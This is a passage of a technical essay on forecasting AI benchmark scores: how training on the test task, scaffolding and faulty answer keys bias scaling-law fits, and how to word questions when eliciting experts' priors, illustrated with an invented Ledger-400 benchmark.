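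The 95% interval for the reproduced exponent was 0.82 to 0.85. It covered only the statistical error in the fit, so an expert who used it as her prior would have been almost certain of a value that better-tuned training runs contradict. Better tuning also lowered the loss considerably for small models but only slightly for large ones, so badly tuned small runs make a loss curve look steeper than it is.

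According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Pearce and Song gave a different explanation, attributing much of the gap to Kaplan leaving embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, out of the model size. The two explanations overlap, since both involve which parts of a model to count. The 2025 paper's own re-examination supports Hoffmann's advice on model size.

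### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice affects comparisons between models. They took 56 base models, which have had no separate fine-tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports had begun to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. The researchers then fitted this formula to the scores:

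score = a · max(0, log C − c_e) + θ · N + r

Here C is pretraining compute, r is the score from random guessing, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise above r, and a is the rate of increase after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Next, they fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tested them again. For multiple-choice tests, the data was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, it was about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

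| Benchmark | Lead before practice | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the leads after practice was statistically significant. The last two rows help to separate the effect of practice from that of leaks. Testers normally score ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. They had a significant lead only when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

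In another check, the researchers recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of older models on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Giving both groups further practice reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

Practice also changed the shape of the curve. On MMLU, older models began to beat random guessing at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. After 64,000 practice examples, that point fell to 5.6 × 10^20, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. An expert thinking of unpractised models would therefore put the start of the rise at more than ten times as much compute as an expert thinking of practised models, and both could be right.

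These results don't rule out better algorithms in the newer models. Many of those models were overtrained, which should have put them behind older models with the same compute, and real improvements may have cancelled out that handicap. The models are also old by now, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2024, and the particular gaps they found are less general than the mechanism behind them.

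### How a spreading recipe inflates the slope

Suppose the true slope is 1.0 logit (unit of log-odds) per tenfold increase in compute, and a training recipe adds 1.5 logits to the score of any model that uses it. An analyst has scores from three levels of compute, each ten times the last. The share of models using the recipe rises from 20% at the lowest level to 50% at the middle level and 80% at the highest.

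Between the lowest and highest levels, the average log-odds rises by 2.0 because of compute and by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 because of the recipe. The total is 2.9 over two tenfold steps, so a line through the scores has a slope of 1.45. In general,

fitted slope = k + g · d

where k is the true slope, g is the recipe's gain in logits and d is the rise in the share of models using it per tenfold increase in compute. Here that gives 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 1.45. Statisticians call the extra 0.45 omitted-variable bias, and collecting more models that follow the same pattern doesn't reduce it.

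For the next two tenfold steps, the fitted line predicts another 2.9 logits. But only 20% of models don't yet use the recipe, so the true gain is at most 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. Starting from a score of 12% on a benchmark with a ceiling of 100%, the forecast is 71% and the true result is at most 58%. Once all models use the recipe, each further pair of steps adds only 2.0 logits, but the line still predicts 2.9.

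The line would still be right if something replaced the recipe. For example, a second recipe of the same value would supply the missing 0.6 logits if it spread to 40% of models. Anyone who extrapolates the fitted slope implicitly assumes that such a replacement will appear. The assumption may be reasonable, because developers keep looking for new recipes, but it is a judgement about the future, and an expert should have the chance to disagree with it.

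### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing, which gives all models the same level of practice. The recipe then no longer varies with scale, and d in the formula above is close to zero.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This is encouraging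 for anyone building a prior, because curves from earlier benchmarks are a better guide to a new one if they all mostly reflect the same ability.

However, the result depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the source. Many benchmarks also have no training set.

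Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning, has two stages. First, the model trains on a single example with a known answer, mainly to learn the format. Then it answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that agree with the majority, without using the answer key. Changing the initial example altered accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

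After this treatment, the 27-point advantage of the fine-tuned models almost disappeared. For a small Llama model, the advantage on MATH500 fell from 49.4 points to 5.8. But the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model, stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But reinforcement learning on hundreds of mathematics problems might also teach a base model some of the reasoning that the fine-tuned models had already learned. Equal practice would remove the difference in scores either way, so its disappearance doesn't show which explanation is right. This matters less for forecasting than for explaining the gains, as long as the forecast is explicitly about scores after practice.

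The method has limits where forecasters most need it. Majority voting is a poor guide to whether code is correct, and Wang and Heckel have not yet tried the method on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The first stage is essential on unfamiliar tasks. When they skipped it on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Both kinds of practice also require retraining the model, which outsiders generally can't do with the leading closed models. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model as its users will receive it, so a forecast about released products needs the ordinary test score.

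### Recipe terms, separate curves and conventions

When equal practice is impossible, the analyst can add the recipe to the curve:

ln(score / (c − score)) = k(x − m) + g · z

Here z is 1 for a model that used the recipe and 0 for one that did not, and g has its own prior. In the worked example, this statistical model would recover the true slope of 1.0, because every level of compute includes models with and without the recipe.

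A prior for g has to be specific to the recipe and the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used fine-tuning to produce gains equivalent to about 0.3 logits on MMLU and 0.9 on GSM8K near a score of 50%. In the Llama comparison, fine-tuning raised the base model's score from 0.6% to 50%, a gain of 5.1 logits. An expert who knows the recipe can say which of these cases is closest.

The analyst often does not know z, because developers seldom describe their training data in detail. In the formula of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the recipe term θ · N uses the date of training as a stand-in for z. A date is always available, but its coefficient also includes the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time, including overtraining and better algorithms.

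Fitting a separate curve for each recipe avoids the assumption that a recipe adds the same number of logits at every scale. The OLMo results give a reason to doubt that assumption, since the format affected the slope too. But a new recipe may have only three or four models, all with similar compute, and a curve fitted to them would barely constrain the slope or the ceiling. A compromise is to give the curves a common slope and ceiling but separate midpoints. This is equivalent to a recipe term, and it lets the expert think of the gain as a multiple of compute. With a slope of 1.0 logit per power of ten of compute, a recipe that adds 1.5 logits moves the midpoint by 1.5 powers of ten, which has the same effect as about 32 times the compute.

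Another option is not to separate the recipe at all and to state a convention, such as "the best score that any developer has reported by the end of the year". Experts can understand this easily and check it later, and it includes whatever developers actually do. But the fitted slope then combines compute, practice, post-training and the number of attempts. Its prior should come from people with a view on all of these, and the analyst shouldn't use it to predict what extra compute alone would achieve. The convention also has to settle who runs the test, with which tools, and how many attempts count. (The exact wording of such questions comes later.)

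Separate curves are the natural choice for a developer planning its next training run, because the developer can train several small models on the recipe it intends to use. A public forecast of the best score probably needs a convention and a separate question to the experts about the spread of recipes. A recipe term suits historical comparisons if the analyst can find out which models used the recipe.

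### Forecasting through another measure

An analyst can also predict a benchmark score in two stages, usually by predicting loss from compute and then the score from loss. Loss improves steadily even while small models score close to zero on the benchmark. But the second stage still depends on the training recipe, because a model trained on tasks like those in the benchmark can outscore another with the same loss.

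Scores on other benchmarks can serve as the intermediate measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is an S-curve in the difference between capability and difficulty. Practice for a single benchmark has little effect on a model's capability number, so it mostly appears as a gap between the actual and expected scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected and Gemini 2.0 Flash worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different tasks. An analyst could use such gaps to set a rough prior for each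 developer's recipe term. Some of each gap may come from test procedures, though, because many scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

A newer approach keeps the benchmark and makes it easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models varying amounts of help, for example by showing them the first part of a worked solution. They fitted one curve to all the results:

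score = L + (A − L) · σ(β₁x + β₂H + β₃)

Here x is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, σ is the logistic function, and L and A are the lowest and highest scores on the curve. A further term keeps the score from falling below a fixed minimum. Along this curve, one unit of help has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in scale, so small models that score near zero without help can still help estimate the slope. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

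The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained on one recipe with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. A stronger model that had seen the solution helped each model by influencing its choice of each word. With this help, a curve fitted to models with at most 10^20 operations predicted the largest model's GSM8K score, 25.9%, to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when fitted to models with up to 10^22 operations. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the ordinary curve's worst case, it was fitted to only two small models and predicted a score of nearly 100% when the true score was 12%, while the forecast using hints was off by 3 points.

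These figures compare hints with an S-curve on unaided scores, so they do not show whether hints beat the two-stage method. The two-stage method is also difficult to apply to Delphi. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that Delphi's own models scored no better than chance, so Held, who introduced the series, had to use outside models to convert loss into accuracy. Those models may have had different training recipes.

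Hints do not remove confounding either. If larger models have had more practice, the slope of the hinted curve will include the effect of that practice. Hints do let the analyst use small models that all share the intended recipe, which reduces the need for old models whose recipes are unknown. Even then, single training runs are unreliable. With one run at each level of compute, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points, compared with 3.3 when the researchers averaged several runs at most levels.

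When a stronger model provides the help, the ceiling A in this formula reflects how well that helper can do, so it should not serve as the prior for the highest score that future models could reach unaided.

### Two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

Test-time choices need the same attention as training choices. An AI agent runs a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, instructions and sometimes several attempts. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified separately for weak and strong scaffolding.

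The weak version used results from 17 models run in one simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The strong version added the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was large even for a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a gap of 1.2 logits. At a slope of 1.0, that equals the effect of using about 16 times as much compute.

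The forecasts came from extending the trend in chatbot ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and converting the ratings into benchmark scores. The forecast score for January 2026 was 54% with weak scaffolding and 87% with strong scaffolding, so the gap had grown to 1.7 logits. One likely reason is that the scaffolds on the leaderboards had been improving along with the models, so the slope of the strong-scaffolding curve included both kinds of progress. Scores were forecast to reach 90% around March 2026 with strong scaffolding, but not until January 2028 with weak scaffolding.

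By the end of 2025, the best scores developers reported were about 80%, including Anthropic's 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The strong forecast was somewhat too high but much closer than the weak one. These scores don't show that the weak forecast was wrong, because its 54% applied to the researchers' simple scaffold, while Anthropic chose its own test set-up.

Even that scaffold would not have held test-time effort constant, because newer models reason much more before they answer. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this. A convention for agents should therefore specify a token budget and a number of attempts as well as a scaffold.

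The benchmark soon became less useful. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the hardest problems had faulty tests. In September, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). An expert asked in 2025 to predict scores for 2027 would have had to consider whether anyone would still report them.

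### What an expert's prior can and cannot repair

In the worked example, a recipe term solved the problem because some models at every level of compute lacked the recipe. Suppose instead that every developer increases practice in step with compute, so that models at the three levels get 20%, 50% and 80% of the full amount of practice. If the full amount adds g logits and the slope is k, the data determine only that k + 0.3g = 1.45. A slope of 1.0 with a gain of 1.5 and a slope of 1.3 with a gain of 0.5 both fit perfectly.

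An expert can choose between these combinations when the data can't. If practice stops at 100%, the gain over the next two tenfold steps is 2k + 0.2g, which equals 2.9 − 0.4g:

| Expert's value for g | Implied slope k | Forecast gain over two tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 logits |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 logits |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 logits |

If her prior for g has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecast gain has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. From a starting score of 12%, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 67%. This improves on the fitted line, which gives 71% and makes no allowance for the recipe.

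But these data cannot show whether the expert is wrong about g, because all the rows in the table fit equally well. Another hundred models with the same link between practice and compute would only make the estimate of 1.45 more precise, and the posterior for g would still be identical to her prior. An analyst who reports the slope should state this, or readers may mistake the slope for a measurement.

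The ambiguity matters only if the link changes. If practice could keep rising at the same pace, the gain would be 2.9 logits whatever the value of g. It is worth asking experts how much further the recipe can spread and whether another is likely to follow, because their answers determine whether the analyst needs to know g.

When it does matter, a small experiment can help more than questioning the expert further. Training two copies of a small model, one with the full amount of practice and one without, separates the effect of the recipe from the effect of scale. If the comparison measures g with a standard error of 0.2, the standard deviation of the forecast gain falls from 0.2 to about 0.07. The expert then mainly needs to judge whether the recipe would help a much larger model by the same amount.

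## Choosing the observable quantities to ask about

To set priors for an S-curve's slope k, midpoint m and ceiling c, an analyst needs at least three answers from an expert, plus one about how much individual models vary. Some questions narrow down a parameter much better than others, and a small change in wording can turn a question about the curve into one about something else.

The examples in this section use an invented benchmark, Ledger-400, which consists of 400 bookkeeping tasks that a program marks right or wrong.

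### Which score informs which parameter

Suppose an expert expects models trained with 10^25 operations of effective compute to average 27% on Ledger-400, and models trained with 10^26 to average 54%. If the analyst knows the ceiling, these two answers determine the slope and the midpoint. If he doesn't, they leave the ceiling open, just as early benchmark scores do:

| Ceiling | Slope | Midpoint | Score at 10^27 | Score at 10^28 |
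|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.68 | 10^25.3 | 66% | 69% |
| 90% | 1.25 | 10^25.7 | 76% | 85% |
| 100% | 1.15 | 10^25.9 | 79% | 92% |

A third answer can separate these curves only if it concerns much more compute. The curves with ceilings of 90% and 100% are 3 percentage points apart at 10^27 operations, which is less than most experts could distinguish, and 7 points apart at 10^28. With a slope of 1.25, a curve reaches 95% of its ceiling about 2.4 powers of ten above the midpoint, so the ceiling question should concern compute at least that far above the midpoint. However, nobody has experience of models trained with that much compute.

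The two lower levels shouldn't be too close. If they differed only by a factor of two, the expected scores would be about 8 points apart, and an expert who rounds each answer to the nearest 5 could get the difference wrong by up to 5 points. If they differed by a factor of ten, the expected scores would be 27 points apart, so the same rounding would matter much less.

### Faulty items and the ceiling

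Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling however capable the model is, because a model gets no credit for correctly solving a task whose listed answer is wrong.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how large this effect can be. Epoch AI, which combines scores from 59 benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, gives the error rate of the first version as 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest tier. The highest possible scores were therefore about 57% and 60%. Before fitting its model, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score as 1. For a guessing rate g and an error rate e, this amounts to

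rescaled score = (raw score − g) / (1 − e − g)

On Tiers 1–3, where g is essentially zero, a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. On a multiple-choice test with four options and no errors, a raw score of 30% becomes 7%, because guessing alone earns 25%.

An analyst who overlooks the errors gets both the ceiling and the slope wrong. Suppose raw scores on Tiers 1–3 had been 14% at one level of compute and 28% at ten times as much. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve through these points reaches 69% after another hundredfold increase in compute, which is 12 points above the 57% that correct answers could earn. With a ceiling of 57%, the curve reaches 51%.

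A model can exceed the limit by matching a wrong answer key, either because it makes the same mistake as the problem's author or because it has memorised the key. Benchmark owners also correct their tests, so an elicitation question has to name the version. When a model has results on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the newer results.

Most benchmarks have no published error rate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and noted that reliable estimates of the ceiling are rarely available, so they used the highest observed score instead. That is reasonable for judging whether a benchmark can still tell today's best models apart, but doing the same in a forecast would mean assuming that progress has ended. The highest score is better used as a rough lower limit for the ceiling.

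An audit can supply the upper limit. If an accountant checks 100 of the Ledger-400 tasks and finds 4 faulty, then, starting from a flat prior, the error rate probably lies between 2% and 10% (a 95% interval). The highest possible score is therefore between 90% and 98%, which rules out the last row of the table above. Checking all 400 tasks would remove nearly all of this uncertainty, and would take a few days for an accountant with no knowledge of AI.

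Models may also level off below the limit that the test sets. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and stagnated when they are merely indistinguishable. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, as it has on some earlier benchmarks. An expert who says that "scores will stick at 60%" might be thinking of faulty tasks or of a weakness in current models, and the analyst needs to know which. He can separate the two by writing the ceiling as

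c = (1 − e) · q

where q is the share of sound tasks that models would eventually solve. With an error rate of 5% and q at 90%, the ceiling is 85.5%. The accountant can provide e, and the AI expert only has to judge q.

### One model's score or the average

The question has to make clear whether it is about one model's score or the average score, because uncertainty about one model's score includes the scatter of models around the curve as well as uncertainty about the curve itself. Suppose the expert's uncertainty about the average score at 10^26 operations has a standard deviation of 5 points, and individual models scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 8 points. Her uncertainty about one model's score then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 8²) = 9.4 points. Her 90% interval is 46% to 62% for the average and 38% to 70% for the next model.

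Both intervals correctly answer the questions the expert was asked. But if the analyst treats the second as an interval for the average, the prior's variance is 3.6 times too large, and the expert's knowledge gets only 28% of the weight it should have against the data. With a ceiling of 90% and the same uncertainty at both levels of compute, treated as independent, the slope's standard deviation also rises from 0.35 to 0.66. Its 95% interval widens from 0.6 to 1.9 to roughly −0.05 to 2.6, which includes curves on which more compute lowers the score. If the analyst then adds the scatter again to forecast a single model's score, it is counted twice, and the forecast's standard deviation is 12.4 points instead of 9.4.

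An expert can also make the opposite mistake. Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, doubt that people asked about a single observation really allow for their uncertainty about the scatter. An expert may instead settle on one estimate of it and answer as if that were certain. Their method avoids such questions. It assumes that the population is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and asks for six judgements:

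1. The expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value for a single member of the population.
2. She gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of her belief about the mean, and the analyst fits a normal distribution to them.
3. She supposes that the mean is exactly her own best guess, and considers what share θ of the population lies between that value and a point w above it. She gives the 5th and 95th percentiles for θ.

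Each value of θ implies a standard deviation:

σ = w / Φ⁻¹(θ + ½)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a cumulative share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations from the mean. The more members lie close to the mean, the smaller σ must be.

Alhussain and Oakley tried the method with a translator who was judging how long he would take to translate a page of a book. He put the mean between 30 and 40 minutes. Assuming a mean of 35, he judged that 33% to 40% of pages would take between 35 and 45 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of 7.8 to 10.3 minutes. The analyst then told him that his answers implied the fifth-quickest page in a hundred would take between 12 and 23 minutes. He thought that was too long and lowered the percentages to between 30% and 35%, which raised the standard deviation to between 9.6 and 11.9 minutes. The task was not easy for him, even after three practice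 exercises.

For Ledger-400, the analyst would replace "What will the next model with 10^26 operations score?" with two questions:

- "Imagine that 100 developers each train a model with 10^26 operations. What would their average score be?"
- "Suppose that average turned out to be 54%. How many of the 100 models would score between 54% and 62%?"

With 100 models, scatter adds less than a point to the uncertainty about the average. If the expert's answer to the second question is 25 to 40 models, σ is between 6.2 and 11.9 points. The 8-point interval follows Alhussain and Oakley's advice to make the interval's width, w, about a third of the distance from the best guess to the highest plausible value, taken here as 78%. They also advise stating w in advance, so that the expert doesn't take it as a hint.

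The answer to the second question is a share of models, and the expert's uncertainty about that share is a probability. Even professionals can confuse the two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, presented in *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted on average that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a rapid-progress scenario best matched reality. The institute first reported this figure as the scenario's probability and later corrected the error.

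Scatter can't be symmetrical near the bottom or top of a curve, because scores can't fall below zero or rise above the ceiling. For quantities between 0 and 1, Alhussain and Oakley suggest applying the method to the log-odds and asking for the median instead of the mean. On Ledger-400, with a ceiling c of 90%, the corresponding scale is ln(score / (c − score)). A scatter of 8 points around an average of 54% is about 0.37 on that scale, and 0.37 around an average of 5% is less than 2 points.

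### Asking for a score or for a date

Many forecasts are about dates rather than compute. An analyst can ask for the score on a given date ("What will be the highest score on Ledger-400 at the end of 2028?") or the date when a given score is first reached ("When will a model first score 60%?").

A question that fixes the date always has an answer, but one that fixes the score may not, because models may never reach that score, as with time horizons under the saturating trend. The analyst therefore has to ask first how likely it is that any model will ever reach the score, a step surveys often skip. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted a gamma distribution to each researcher's three answers about the arrival of human-level AI. They point out that this forces the probability to reach 100% eventually, whatever the researcher believed. That mostly affects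 the distant future in a forecast about AI in general, but in a benchmark forecast it would discard the expert's opinion about the ceiling.

Fixed scores also work badly where the curve is flat. With a ceiling of 90% and a slope of 1.25, going from 85% to 88% takes nearly six times the compute, so an expert who is quite sure about the curve could still be wrong by years about the date. A date is easy to interpret around the middle of the curve, because the date when scores pass half the ceiling is the midpoint of a curve plotted against time.

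Some evidence suggests that people can forecast scores at a fixed date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that covered five benchmarks and finds the median forecast mostly accurate. But those forecasts were for one year ahead, and setting a prior for a ceiling requires forecasts about much later models.

If the quantity is the highest score so far, which never falls, forecasts of the score at a given date must agree with forecasts of when a given score will be reached. The probability that the record is at least 60% at the end of 2028 is the same as the probability that some model has reached 60% by then. In practice, people's answers are often inconsistent. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better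 and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly chosen half gave the probability that this would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second.

Earlier surveys had found the same effect. In the 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, timelines were 57% shorter when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities than when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Respondents may take the years offered as a hint about the sensible range, though neither survey establishes the cause. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

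It is unclear whether fixed years still produce later dates than fixed probabilities. The survey's fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024 and came out in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year given a 50% chance was 2042 when the question was about all tasks and 2098 when it was about all occupations. That gap is also a large effect of wording, but a separate one.

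These dates are now outdated as forecasts, but the gap still matters to anyone building a prior, because a model that covers the same distance in 34 years instead of 17 has half the yearly slope. Averaging the two forms, as Grace and colleagues did, makes sense for a survey whose respondents can't be asked again. In an interview, the analyst can do better by asking for scores at fixed dates, adding one question about the date of a score near the middle of the curve, and showing the expert any conflict so that she can decide which answer to change.

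### Conditional and unconditional questions

A question about the score at the end of 2028 is unconditional, so the expert has to forecast how much developers will spend and what methods they will use, as well as the resulting score. A conditional question specifies the compute and methods: "If developers trained models with 10^26 operations of effective compute, using this recipe and these test conditions, what would their average score be?"

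To set priors on the parameters of a scaling law, an analyst needs the expert's forecasts of the score conditional on the inputs, because the law describes how the score depends on them. An unconditional forecast can be much more uncertain. Suppose the expert expects a typical leading model at the end of 2028 to use 10^26 operations, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. Near a score of 54%, the curve with a ceiling of 90% rises by 27 points per power of ten, so uncertainty about compute adds a standard deviation of 13.5 points. Combined with standard deviations of 5 points for the curve and 8 for scatter, this gives a total of 16.5 points for one model. Only 9% of that variance comes from uncertainty about the curve, so an analyst who used the unconditional forecast would be treating uncertainty about compute budgets as uncertainty about scaling.

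An unconditional answer is still usable if the analyst models the inputs too:

p(score at date t) = ∫∫ p(score | x, θ) · p(x | t) · p(θ) dx dθ

Here x is the logarithm of effective compute, p(x | t) is the forecast of compute at date t, and θ stands for the curve's parameters. The analyst looks for a prior p(θ) that, combined with the compute forecast, reproduces the expert's answer. This version assumes compute and the parameters are independent. If the expert thinks a steep curve would attract more investment, the compute forecast must also depend on θ.

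The analyst should use the expert's own compute forecast. If she was thinking of 10^26 operations when she said 54%, but the analyst assumes 10^26.5, he will spread the rise from 27% at 10^25 over one and a half powers of ten instead of one. He will then estimate a slope of 0.84 instead of 1.25, although they disagree only about how much compute will be used.

Even with the right forecast, the calculation is very sensitive to the total the expert gives. In the example, subtracting the variances for compute and scatter from the total leaves 5 points for the curve. If the expert had said 17.5 points instead of 16.5, the remainder would be 7.7. If she had said 15.5, the remaining variance would be negative, which is impossible. Few people can state their own uncertainty to the nearest point, so an unconditional answer is a poor substitute for a conditional one. It is more useful as a check,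 because anyone can look up the result at the end of 2028, whereas a model that meets the conditions may never be trained.

The conditions in a question need careful wording, and published surveys often specify only some of them. For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents therefore didn't have to predict whether a laboratory would bother, but they still had to predict how good methods would be by then. The survey also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when it asked about all tasks, but not when it asked about all occupations. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the gap between the two forecasts, which was about 70 years in 2023.

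The expert may also not take the condition seriously. Alhussain and Oakley warn that people may not treat hypothetical data as they would real data, so they ask the expert to suppose only that her own best guess is right. For a scaling law, the lower compute levels should be ones she expects developers to reach soon. The highest level can't be one of these, so the question about it should not specify a year. Otherwise she might imagine a sudden jump in spending and reason about what caused it.

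### Five questions for Ledger-400

The AI expert first reads a page of conditions. All developers use the same documented training recipe, but each has its own data and engineers. Each model gets one attempt at every task, with the same tools and a limit of one million tokens. "Operations" means effective compute, measured relative to the methods of October 2026. An accountant answers the first question, and the AI expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each of the others.

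| Question | What it informs |
|---|---|
| 1. How many of the 400 tasks have a wrong answer key or are impossible to solve as written? | Upper limit on the ceiling c |
| 2. If 100 developers each trained a model with 10^25 operations, what would their average score be? | Midpoint m, together with question 3 |
| 3. Suppose that average equals your median. What would the average be for 100 models with 10^26 operations? | Slope k |
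| 4. Leaving out the faulty tasks, what average would 100 models with 10^28 operations reach, in whatever year that becomes affordable? | Share q of sound tasks that models eventually solve, and so the ceiling c |
| 5. Suppose the average at 10^26 operations equals your median. How many of the 100 models would score between that average and 8 points above it? | Scatter σ around the curve |

Question 3 starts from the expert's answer to question 2 because her errors at the two levels are probably correlated. If she is too optimistic about 10^25 operations, she is likely to be too optimistic about 10^26 as well, so treating the answers as independent overstates her uncertainty about the slope. Suppose that, given an average of 27% at the lower level, her uncertainty about the higher one has a standard deviation of 4 points. With a ceiling of 90%, the slope then has a standard deviation of 0.19,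 about half the 0.35 obtained by treating the two scores as independent.

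## Selecting, questioning and combining experts

An accountant can answer the first question about Ledger-400, but the other four need people who know how AI models improve. The analyst has to find these experts, question them without steering their answers, and combine their opinions into one prior.

### Whom to ask

In *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens recommend about eight experts and think four can be enough. The number matters less than whether the experts draw on different information. Suppose eight experts have read the same reports and tried the same models, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their estimates is then only about as accurate as the average from 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent experts. A benchmark designer, an engineer who trains models and a professional forecaster could easily provide more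 information together than eight colleagues from one laboratory.

Choosing experts by their general views on AI doesn't seem to improve accuracy. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares participants in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025. Those who expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A panel should still include both groups, because they probably disagree about ceilings, which a one-year forecast hardly tests.

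### A session from briefing to revision

The session starts with a briefing in which the facilitator, who may also be the analyst, goes through the conditions of each question, explains what the forecast is for and shows the expert any relevant earlier curves. The facilitator then gives the expert a primer in probability if she needs one.

The expert then answers practice questions whose answers the analyst knows, such as the score of an obscure model on an older benchmark. She gives a 90% interval for each of ten quantities and finds out how many contain the true value. If only six do, she has good reason to give wider intervals from then on.

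For each real question, the facilitator asks first for the lowest and highest plausible values. The expert can then give quantiles. In the quartile method, she names a value that the quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and then divides each half in the same way. Alternatively, she can place 20 chips in the bins of a histogram, each chip standing for a probability of 5%. Here an expert does this for the average score on Ledger-400 of models trained with 10^26 operations:

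| Average score | Chips at first | Chips after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 42–45% | 1 | 0 |
| 45–48% | 2 | 1 |
| 48–51% | 3 | 3 |
| 51–54% | 4 | 4 |
| 54–57% | 4 | 4 |
| 57–60% | 3 | 3 |
| 60–63% | 2 | 3 |
| 63–66% | 1 | 2 |

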